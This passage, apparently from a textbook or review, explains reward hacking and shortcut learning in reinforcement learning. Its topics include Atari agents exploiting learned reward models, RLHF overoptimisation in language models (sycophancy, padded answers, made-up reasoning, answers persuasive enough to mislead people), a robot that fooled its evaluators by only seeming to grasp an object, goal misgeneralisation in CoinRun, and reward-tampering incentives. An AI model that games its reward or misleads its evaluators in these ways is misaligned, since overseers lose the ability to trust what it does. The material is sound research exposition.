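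Another approach that needs no description of the exploit is to give uncertain rewards less weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) does this when several Q-networks give different values for an action or when ratings of it vary, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The method depends on wrong rewards tending to be uncertain. Osei's sensor makes the same mistake every time, so after the robot had covered enough squares, the Q-networks would probably all learn the same wrong value.

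## Rewards learned from people: Atari agents that exploit the reward model

A person watching Osei's cleaning robot would see it lay a rug over the dirt. Krakovna and colleagues point out that people can often judge an outcome more easily than they can specify it. A designer can therefore collect human judgements of an agent's behaviour and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model's output then serves as the designed reward.

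A DQN trains on 50 million decisions per game, too many for people to judge each one. A reward model learns from people's judgements of a small sample of play and supplies the reward for the rest. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way on Atari games and simulated robots. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined the method with an agent from the DQN family and tested what happens when the judgements stop.

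### From choices to rewards

A human annotator compares two clips of the agent's play, each 25 decisions or about 1.7 seconds long. The annotator picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

The reward model takes four successive screens as input, as a DQN does, and outputs one number $\hat r(o)$, the predicted reward at that moment. A comparison doesn't state any rewards, so training needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. For two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the rule is

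$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_{o\in\sigma^1}\hat r(o)}{\exp\sum_{o\in\sigma^1}\hat r(o)+\exp\sum_{o\in\sigma^2}\hat r(o)}$$

The left-hand side is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first clip. It depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If the first clip's rewards add up to 2 and the second's to 1, the probability is about 73%. A difference of 3 raises it to 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings used to predict who will win.

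The training program then adjusts the reward model to make the annotator's actual choices more probable, by minimising

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big(m\log p+(1-m)\log(1-p)\big)$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons. For each one, $p$ is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first clip, and $m$ is 1 if the annotator chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, choosing the first clip adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing the second adds 1.31, so the model learns more from choices it did not predict. Both teams assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps a few mistakes from having too much influence.

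Adding the same amount to the reward at every step changes the totals of both clips being compared equally, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point. This would matter in a game that can end, because an agent that earned a little for every step would prolong the game. Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of lives and games from the agent, which made its play one continuous episode, so a constant addition has no effect on the best policy. They also blacked out the score on the screen.

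Comparisons also convey the size of a reward poorly. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if it happens to receive comparisons with clips whose rewards fall between the two.

### Training a DQN without the score

The agent in these experiments was DQfD, which learns partly from recordings of human play. Training went as follows:

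1. An expert games tester recorded between three and nine games, and the agent learned to imitate them.
2. The agent played, the program cut random clips from its play, and the annotator compared 500 pairs.
3. The reward model trained on these comparisons. The agent then trained on the recordings again, with the model supplying the rewards.
4. The agent played 100,000 steps, learning from predicted rewards.
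5. The annotator compared more pairs from the latest play, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far.

The last two steps repeated 500 times, for a total of 50 million agent steps.

A standard DQN stores the reward in each record of its replay memory. Here the program left the reward out and computed it from the current reward model each time it drew a record. A correction to the model therefore changed the rewards for old experience as well as new.

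The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, which would take about nine hours at the rate of 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. The clips cover at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the agent's play. In some runs, the program added automatic comparisons, which paired the agent's early clips with clips from the recordings and marked the recording as better.

In most runs, a program with access to the game's score replaced the human annotator and chose whichever clip earned more. These *synthetic labels* made it easier to repeat experiments and measure the reward model's errors, but they also indirectly introduced information about the score into training. The other runs used human contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning.

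### Results on nine games

The table compares average scores for the human recordings, the agent trained on a learned reward (with the full schedule of synthetic labels plus automatic comparisons), and DQfD trained on the real score.

| Game | Human recordings | Learned reward | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
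| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues describe their agents' performance as superhuman in Pong and in Enduro, a car-racing game. They compare the agents with a single tester, who usually lost at Pong and whom they describe as relatively poor at Enduro. Agents did even better at Enduro without the recordings, scoring about 1,600 points. In Breakout, the agents' average score also beat the tester's best score of 79, but scores varied widely from run to run, depending on whether the agent discovered the tunnel behind the wall.

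With only about 1,000 comparisons, the method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. But comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Annotators can only compare clips of what the agent does, and when neither clip contains anything worth rewarding, they label the pair a tie. The recordings solved this by taking the agent to places where rewards occur. In Private Eye, the annotators' comparisons seriously harmed the agent unless the program also generated comparisons automatically from the recordings.

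In Seaquest, the experimental design introduced a fault. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agent never learned to surface. Because the agent received no signal at the end of a game, the researchers had the synthetic annotator count the ending as a penalty. The penalty was small, and the agent gained more by staying down and using the extra time to shoot enemies. The comparisons also didn't capture how many more points the game gives for bringing rescued divers to the surface.

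### Freezing the reward model

To test the reward models further, Ibarz and colleagues froze the one from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, even though the reward model was good from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. The reward model's predicted reward rose during training while the agent's actual score collapsed.

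*Specification Gaming Examples*, the list behind Krakovna and colleagues' article, describes what the agents did:

- In Hero, the reward model rewarded actions that seemed to lead to shooting a spider but barely missed it.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, it gave the reward for the key too early, for an action that seemed to lead to grabbing the key but did not.
- In Private Eye, it rewarded actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but did not.

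All three exploits are near misses, and Ibarz and colleagues attribute them to poor timing in the learned reward. The preference formula uses only a clip's total reward, so it gives little information about which moment in the clip earned it. Suppose the model gives the reward for the key five steps too early, when the explorer jumps towards it. A 25-step clip can include the jump, the key or both in 30 positions. In 20 of them it includes both, so the model's total is correct and the comparison doesn't reveal the error. Clips of jumps that missed the key would reveal it, but they were probably rare in the original run, where the agent had learned to go on and take the key. A new agent could find that the jump alone earns the reward, and it could repeat a failed jump, whereas the key disappears once the explorer has it.

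The fault was in the reward model, while the game's scoring and the learning algorithm worked properly. The agents exploited the model's errors without tampering with it. Careless annotators apparently did not cause those errors. The frozen models came from the best of several runs, and only the synthetic set-ups had several runs, so the models must have learned from labels that matched the score.

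When annotators keep labeling clips during training, they tend to catch exploits. As the agent narrowly misses the spider more often, more clips of near misses appear in the random sample. The annotator does not prefer these clips, so the reward model learns to give near misses less reward, including those already in the agent's records. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploits only with frozen reward models. In ordinary runs, the score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

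This correction is not immediate. The schedule's formula implies that the labelling rate fell during training from about 53 comparisons per 100,000 steps to about 5. Human annotators worked in batches about every 1.2 million steps, or 22 hours of play. An agent could exploit an error for that long before anyone saw it, which is harmless in a video game.

The experiment also stopped the feedback and replaced the agent at the same time. A new agent encounters situations that the old one never did, and the reward model may be wrong about them. Freezing the reward model and letting the original agent continue would have shown how much of the damage came from each change.

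### The endless rally in Pong

Christiano and colleagues had already seen a similar failure in Pong, with an agent that used A2C rather than a DQN. In one test, they gathered all 5,000 synthetic comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

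An untrained agent loses nearly every point, so early clips show many lost points and few wins. A reward model trained on them can learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that getting it past the opponent is good. Suppose the model gives −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else. Winning a point then earns nothing and starts another point, which the agent might lose. The best policy for that reward is to keep the rally going forever, which earns 0 at no risk.

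This fits Christiano and colleagues' explanation that the model captured only part of the true reward because the agent's play later changed. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) instead emphasise that the model had to estimate rewards in situations it had no feedback on, and could overestimate them. Either error would produce the rally. With comparisons throughout training, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong, even with only 3,300 of them.

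Like the Pong agent, the Tennis agents that did not serve avoided losing points without winning any. The reward in Tennis favoured winning, but those agents had not learned how. The Pong agent could evidently return the ball indefinitely, but its learned reward gave it no incentive to score.

### What annotators contribute

Annotators can express goals that a score does not capture. Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons to train an agent to drive level with the other cars in Enduro, a game that awards points for overtaking. In less than an hour, they used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), its researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same task, and the formula produced a less elegant backflip.

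People can also make a familiar goal easier to learn. An A3C agent rarely overtakes in Enduro by random exploration, so it gets little reward to learn from. Contractors tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained outscored one trained on the real score. (Its results were similar to those of a DQN.)

Human feedback is affordable for a game. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing. Ibarz and colleagues found that adding recorded demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

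Human labels gave clearly better results than synthetic ones only in Beam Rider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Annotators made mistakes in 5–10% of comparisons. Random mistakes at that rate had little effect in most games, but considerably worsened results in Montezuma's Revenge.

Annotators caused other problems by consistently preferring the wrong thing. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the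 same fruitless behaviour. The bicycle agent, which earned points for riding towards its goal but lost none for riding away, had the same problem.

The instructions may contribute to such errors. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got there. This makes the task quick, but nobody can recognise a long loop in a 1.7-second clip. Someone comparing clips of CoastRunners might well prefer the boat that hits a target, and the reward model would then reproduce the fault in the score. Longer clips would help, but each comparison would take more time.

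Continued feedback cannot correct an error that the annotators share. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons from the same angle would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

In their 2018 paper on reward modelling, Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. For tasks where people cannot judge the outcome unaided, they suggest using agents trained on simpler tasks to help annotators. They say it is an open question whether designers can prevent exploits in practice, and call this possibly "the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

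### Reward models since Atari

Developers now use the same approach on language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it back to Christiano and colleagues' Atari agents. Annotators compare answers instead of clips, and a reward model scores each new answer. In the standard form, which *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out, training maximises

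$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})\big]$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model $\pi$ moves away from $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, the model training started from, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty discourages answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), such penalties significantly reduce exploits but can also limit real improvement.

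Researchers now call the pattern from Hero *overoptimisation*. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime where raising the predicted reward lowers the true reward. The paper describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed reward model replaced the annotators, much as the game score did in the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the true reward rose and then fell.

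An inaccurate reward model does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its ratings are all wrong but still rank the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-rated answer does no harm. The damage depends on which behaviours the errors favour. This is consistent with the Atari results, where frozen reward models led to a severe drop in only three of the nine games.

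An error in the reward model can do harm even if the bad behaviour never gets the highest reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, and shows that learning can stall for a long time near a bad answer whose predicted reward is merely above the current average, because moving on brings little immediate improvement. The result does not apply directly to DQN, which learns differently, but it resembles what Ibarz and colleagues saw in their reward pits.

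Language models also exploit their reward models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padded answers, agreement with whatever the user believes, and made-up reasoning as other forms of reward hacking. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), reports that models trained on human feedback can become more persuasive, so that people accept wrong answers more often. The robot hand in front of the camera misled its human evaluators in a similar way.

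Recent work gives a less hopeful picture of continued feedback than the Atari experiments did. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of labelling and retraining, with a trusted reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three, and overoptimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most robust approach, but it limited how far the model could improve. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises the view of Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, who expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

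*Adversarial Reward Auditing* freezes the reward model and trains one network to exploit it while a second, the auditor, learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During the main training, the auditor withholds reward from suspicious answers, a check that the frozen Atari reward models lacked. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead adapts the reward model to the changing internal states of the language model it scores.

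*OPRIDE* (2026) used comparisons made by 15 people to train agents on five Atari games, and outperformed earlier methods on all five. It learns from a fixed collection of play, so its developers could not rely on new clips to expose an exploit. They credit part of the improvement to a discount factor that the program adjusts to limit overoptimisation from noisy labels.

In Hero, anyone with access to the score could see that something had gone wrong. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a case where that kind of check fails. The paper studies simulated robots whose rewards come from a model that judges images. During training, the robots' success rate at their task rose, but one kind of failure also became more common, and the reward model did not penalise it. The researchers detected the failure by reading the simulator's record of where everything was.

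## Altered Pong and other changed games: what the trained network has learned to do

A DQN can win at Pong by tracking the ball or, almost as easily, by tracking its opponent's paddle. The reward is sound, since the only way to earn it is to win points. But the network's score is high and its play looks the same either way, so researchers have to change the game to find out which object it relies on.

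### The opponent's paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found this shortcut by building agents whose decisions a person can read (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). Each agent received a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, speeds and distances from each other, instead of raw pixels. The researchers trained a small network on these numbers with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly), then converted it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers. In Pong, the tree chose moves according to the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

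This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball every ten frames. The correlation was 99.6%, so a straight-line prediction from the paddle's height would account for about 99.2% of the variation in the ball's height. A network that relies on the paddle's position therefore makes nearly the same predictions as one that relies on the ball's, and training only corrects errors in predictions. The researchers also note that the ball flickers, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide. This explanation fits DQN less well because its software combines successive frames to remove flicker.

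To test ordinary networks, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the readable agents and PPO agents that learned from pixels fell to the level of random play. DQNs showed similar drops in performance.

Importance maps, a common diagnostic, had not revealed this. They mark the parts of the screen that affect a network's choice, and they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one might expect of a good player. But the maps do not show what the network uses each object for. The Pong values that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015 leave the same question open. The value of "down" dropped as the ball came in above the agent's paddle, but the opponent's paddle was probably at about the same height as the ball, so the network may have been responding to either.

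Delfosse and colleagues fixed their readable agents by deleting the opponent from the list of objects. The retrained agents could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent, so the shortcut had never been necessary. In another experiment, the researchers tried to speed up early learning by adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. With this reward, an agent new to the game hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230. The resulting agents also did not rely on the opponent. An extra reward can influence which objects a network learns to use, even when the original reward already favours the right behaviour.

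### Small changes to many games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran similar tests with HackAtari, a collection of over 224 variations on 33 Atari games. An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024), describes the first version. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes a game by overwriting parts of the console's memory during play. In a Pong variation called "lazy enemy", it keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height while the ball travels towards the agent, so the paddle stays visible but does not move.

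Most of the variations are meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. An agent that fails at a harder game may not be good enough, but failure at an easier one suggests that it never learned the game properly.

The researchers tested DQN and three later members of its family, as well as PPO and IMPALA, which learns a policy alongside its value estimates. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames and received no further training. For comparison, 128 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

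The table shows some of the results. Each score is an average that leaves out the best quarter and the worst quarter of the games that the agent or person played.

| Game | Change | DQN, original | DQN, altered | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | opponent freezes while the ball approaches the agent | 19 | −15 | −15 | −12 |
| Breakout | paddle and ball coloured red | 123 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
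| Space Invaders | shields moved three pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 238 | 287 |
| Frostbite | ice floes lined up and motionless | 5,431 | 198 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Kangaroo | monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 | 19 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Seaquest | enemies removed | 5,916 | 268 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | different maze | 4,232 | 602 | 997 | 674 |
| Star Gunner | mountains removed | 59,269 | 50,838 | 2,436 | 2,937 |

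In at least 12 of the 15 games, DQN lost more than 80% of its lead over random play. People improved in every game except Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist. The change to Bank Heist added police cars that constantly chase the player.

DQN won ordinary Pong by about 21 points to 2 but lost the altered version by about 21 to 6. The ball moves by the same rules in both versions, so an agent that followed only the ball would have had no trouble. DQN must have been using the opponent's position, as Delfosse and colleagues' results suggested. It still did better than random play, which loses almost every point, so it may also have used the ball to some extent.

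The three-pixel shift in Space Invaders is so small that people may not notice it, and it becomes about 1.6 pixels in the shrunken image that a DQN receives. Yet the DQN agent lost almost nine-tenths of its score. It may have learned to shoot and shelter at fixed places on the screen without learning how the shields work. A one-pixel shift reduced DQN's average score to 1,314, though its scores in this game vary too much to measure the effect precisely. The same shift hardly changed PPO's score.

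In Breakout, DQN's score depended on which objects changed colour. Making all the bricks red did no harm, with DQN scoring 144, but making the paddle and ball red reduced its score to 4. DQN receives the game in greyscale, so recolouring an object changes only its brightness. The network had apparently learned to recognise the ball or the paddle partly by its brightness.

### What a drop in score shows

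Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently learn shortcuts and choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. They argue that the altered games are no harder, so difficulty cannot explain the failures. But a game that is no harder for a person may still be harder for a network. Someone who has played Breakout with a ball of one colour will recognise a ball of another, while a network that has seen only one brightness may not detect it. A drop in score shows that the network depended on something that changed, but not whether it was using a shortcut or just receiving images unlike any in its training.

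The Pong result is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the variation directly tested a specific one that the decision trees had already suggested. Kangaroo and Seaquest are harder to interpret, because removing the enemies also removes a source of points. Agents in Kangaroo tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, a loop that the game's scoring encourages. Without monkeys, an agent that has learned only this has no way to score.

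The human results also need careful interpretation, because the participants were beginners whose scores had little room to fall. In Pong, they started at about the score that DQN fell to, and in Space Invaders, DQN still outscored them after its own score fell. They also always played the altered version last, so practice may account for some of their improvement. But the study supports the researchers' more limited claim that most of these changes do not make the games harder for people.

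Some agents coped better than DQN. IMPALA, which used a more complex network, saw its score fall only from 9 to 6 in altered Pong and from 11,514 to 8,252 in altered Space Invaders. On average, it still outperformed expert human players in the altered games, but its performance dropped by more than half in 10 of the 15. New colours had little effect on agents that received objects instead of pixels as input, but these agents still failed under most changes to the way a game worked.

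### The coin at the end of the level

In the hidden-opponent version of Pong, the agents played no better than chance. An agent can also act capably in a changed environment but earn little reward because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *goal misgeneralisation* and contrasts it with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

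Their main example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles. The agent, trained with PPO, started at the left of each level and earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The training levels varied in layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

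The reward was correct throughout, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it only for that. But in the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to exactly the same rewards, so no amount of training on those levels could have favoured one over the other. The agent learned to go to the right-hand end, perhaps because moving right is simpler than recognising a coin.

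Langosco and colleagues give a formal definition that compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour. Let τ be a record of what the agent did in the changed environment. The first explanation is that the agent was pursuing some reward $R$, and the second is that it was following some arbitrary rule $d$ with no aim:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

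η is the weight each reward or rule has before the behaviour is observed. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward and, on average, the first probability is higher than the second. If an agent clears every obstacle on its way to the end of a level, its behaviour is much easier to explain as trying to reach the end than as following an arbitrary rule. The researchers calculated these probabilities only for a small gridworld.

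By this definition, Pong with an invisible opponent looks more like a failure of capability. The network had learned to use the opponent to locate the ball, and it played far worse when it couldn't see the opponent. Both Delfosse et al. and Blüml et al. call such cases "misalignment", a term that covers both kinds of failure.

An agent's substitute goal can also be a step towards the real one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys were useless, and fetching them delayed the reward.

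More varied training helped considerably in CoinRun. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Ignoring the coin in those levels would have lost the agent at most 2% of its reward, so a small difference in reward was enough to separate the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to find the coin anywhere after training with it in random positions within only the last fifth of the level. Another paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent also learned to go for the coin when it continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward there.

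### Whether trained agents seek reward

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that "maximising reward" is a poor description of what a trained reinforcement-learning agent is trying to do, though textbooks commonly describe agents this way. Reward makes a network more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to it, but the network does not necessarily come to aim at reward.

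In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no particular reason to press it, because training has strengthened its decisions about rubbish and none about the button. Turner would call the robot a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chose to get the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward.

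Turner answers the objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In the original CoinRun levels, reaching the end always accompanied reward, and the agent later chose the end over the coin, which fits Turner's argument well. The result is also within the argument's scope, which a 2023 note limits to *model-free policy-gradient* methods such as PPO. These methods learn without a model of how the environment works.

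DQN is also model-free, but it learns values instead of a policy, which matters in some of the replies. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argued that an agent does optimise reward if it chooses the action with the highest estimated future reward and its estimates are fairly accurate. The contributor had in mind agents that plan with a model of their environment. A DQN does not plan, but it also chooses actions by estimated future reward.

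Research on explaining DQNs treats these estimates as predictions. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) modifies the network so that it predicts each of the next several rewards separately instead of their discounted sum. The modified network's outputs give the predicted timing and size of rewards. Atari DQNs could be retrained efficiently to do this, with little effect on their play. The retraining could have taught the networks this information, so the result does not prove that the original networks already contained it. But it is consistent with the view that a DQN's outputs are predictions of reward, unlike the action probabilities of a PPO policy.

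### What happens when a DQN stops learning

A DQN uses the reward only to compute the training target, and the network never receives it as an input. Once training stops, the program no longer computes targets, so the rewards the agent earns cannot change the network. The score may still be visible on the screen, but the network receives it only as part of the picture. *Two notions of a goal* makes the general point that after a training cut-off, an agent only chooses actions and no longer learns from their results.

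In an example from the LessWrong discussion, a network learns to choose between left, which gives a reward of 1, and right, which gives 0. Training then stops, and the rewards swap. A simple network will keep choosing left indefinitely. The contributor describes a policy-gradient network, but a DQN would do the same, because its estimates would stay at about 1 for left and 0 for right, however many times left gave no reward.

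If training continued, the DQN would eventually change its choice. For an agent with a table of values and a step size of 0.1, each unrewarded choice of left would reduce the estimate for left by a tenth. After 22 such choices, that estimate would be just under 0.1. One random choice of right would raise the estimate for right from 0 to 0.1, and the agent would then prefer right.

So a frozen DQN maximises predicted reward, even when the prediction is wrong. The reply to Turner is correct that reward estimates determine a DQN's choices, but those estimates come from past training, and the trained network cannot check them against the actual reward. In Pong with the lazy opponent, it keeps taking the action with the highest estimated value while losing most of the points. Plotting its Q-values during these games would show whether it also keeps predicting that it will win.

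This also affects how to interpret score exploits. Suppose a DQN has learned to die and replay the first level of Road Runner for the seeds. If the designers froze the network and then made seeds worthless, it would keep doing this. The exploit shows that training gave this behaviour a high estimated value, not that the trained network would change its behaviour to match a new reward.

Value estimates can also depend on the wrong feature of a game, as they did in the CoinRun agent. One part of that agent chose actions, and another estimated future reward, much as a DQN does. Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. The part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated reward had come to associate reward with a location. The experiment did not include a DQN, but a DQN has no separate part for choosing actions,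 so an error of this kind would directly determine what it did.

Turner accepts that some value-based methods are guaranteed to eventually produce a policy that pursues a large reward, whatever it is. If a program keeps a table of values for every state and updates them all repeatedly, a large reward anywhere will eventually raise the value of every state from which the agent can reach it. Turner argues that this is irrelevant to real agents, which cannot try everything. It also does not describe the 2015 DQN, which used a network instead of a table and never found the first key in Montezuma's Revenge.

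A frozen network can still respond to reward. The same LessWrong contributor considers a network with memory that receives its past rewards as input and trains on many games in which the rewards swap. Such a network can learn to switch after perhaps five unrewarded choices, and it will still do so once its weights are frozen. It follows reward even if it was trained by a model-free policy-gradient method. This is a good objection to Turner's claim as a general rule, even for the methods the claim was meant to cover. The objection does not apply to the 2015 DQN, which neither receives its rewards as input nor remembers anything beyond four images.

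Another contributor points out that the answer matters for safety. An agent that aims at reward itself has a reason to tamper with whatever produces the reward, so its designers would need to protect that process much more carefully. For an agent like the one in CoinRun, it is more urgent to find out what it has learned to pursue instead of the reward.

### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and generalisation. They argued that an agent in a rich environment would need these abilities to earn as much reward as possible, so a good enough learner would acquire them without a separate objective for each.

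Blüml and colleagues answer that reward will not produce agents with real understanding unless researchers also give them suitable biases and test them properly. These biases are built-in assumptions like those people bring to a game, for example that the world consists of objects that affect one another. Their results show that a high reward in one game is poor evidence of a general ability, but they are weaker evidence against the 2021 proposal, which concerns environments where an agent needs the ability to earn more reward. In ordinary Pong, an agent that follows the opponent's paddle already wins by about 21 to 2, so learning to follow the ball would earn it almost no extra reward.

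The CoinRun experiments suggest that the training games are at least part of the problem, since adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere greatly improved the result without changing the reward or the network. Someone could try the same with Pong by training a DQN on ordinary games mixed with a small share of lazy-opponent games. If it learned to follow the ball, the original reward would be enough with more varied games. If it kept losing to the lazy opponent, that would support Blüml and colleagues' case for built-in assumptions.

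## River Raid and stronger learners: whether skill widens the gap

An agent playing River Raid could score much more by learning what fuel is for, unlike a Pong agent, which would gain almost nothing by learning to follow the ball. The player flies a plane over a river, shoots enemies for points, and has to avoid running out of fuel. Shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while collecting it earns none but lets the player keep flying and score more later. Toromanoff and colleagues reported in 2019 that reinforcement-learning agents did not treat the containers as useful and so died quickly.

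A more skilled agent should do better at River Raid by anyone's standards, because refuelling raises the final score. In CoastRunners, a more skilled agent would probably have circled the lagoon more tightly. Better learners can therefore widen or narrow the gap between the designed reward and the intended goal, depending on the case.

### Why an agent shoots its own fuel

Toromanoff and colleagues blame missing background knowledge, since a person already knows that planes need fuel. Discounting probably contributes. Suppose the plane is on its last life and earns a clipped reward of 1 every 15 decisions, or once a second. With a discount factor of 0.99, flying on for ever is worth

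$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}0.99^{15k}\approx 6.1$$

If the fuel on board is already enough for another $n$ decisions, collecting a container adds only the rewards after that point, which are worth $0.99^n \times 6.1$ now. Shooting the container is worth 1, so the two are equal when $n$ is about 181, or 12 seconds of flight.

The training reward favors shooting containers while more than 12 seconds of fuel remain and collecting them only when less is left. An agent with perfect value estimates would still waste some fuel, and might run out if the next container came too late. But shooting a container with five seconds of fuel left is a mistake even under the training reward, and more training could correct it. With a discount factor of 0.999, the threshold rises to more than four and a half minutes, so the agent should nearly always refuel.

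### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the effects of agents' skill in four environments: River Raid and simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak and insulin treatment for diabetes. For each environment, they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed versions of it, then trained agents on the flawed versions and measured both the flawed and true rewards. They used IMPALA for River Raid, PPO for traffic and COVID, and SAC (soft actor-critic, which also learns a policy directly) for insulin, so none of the agents was a DQN.

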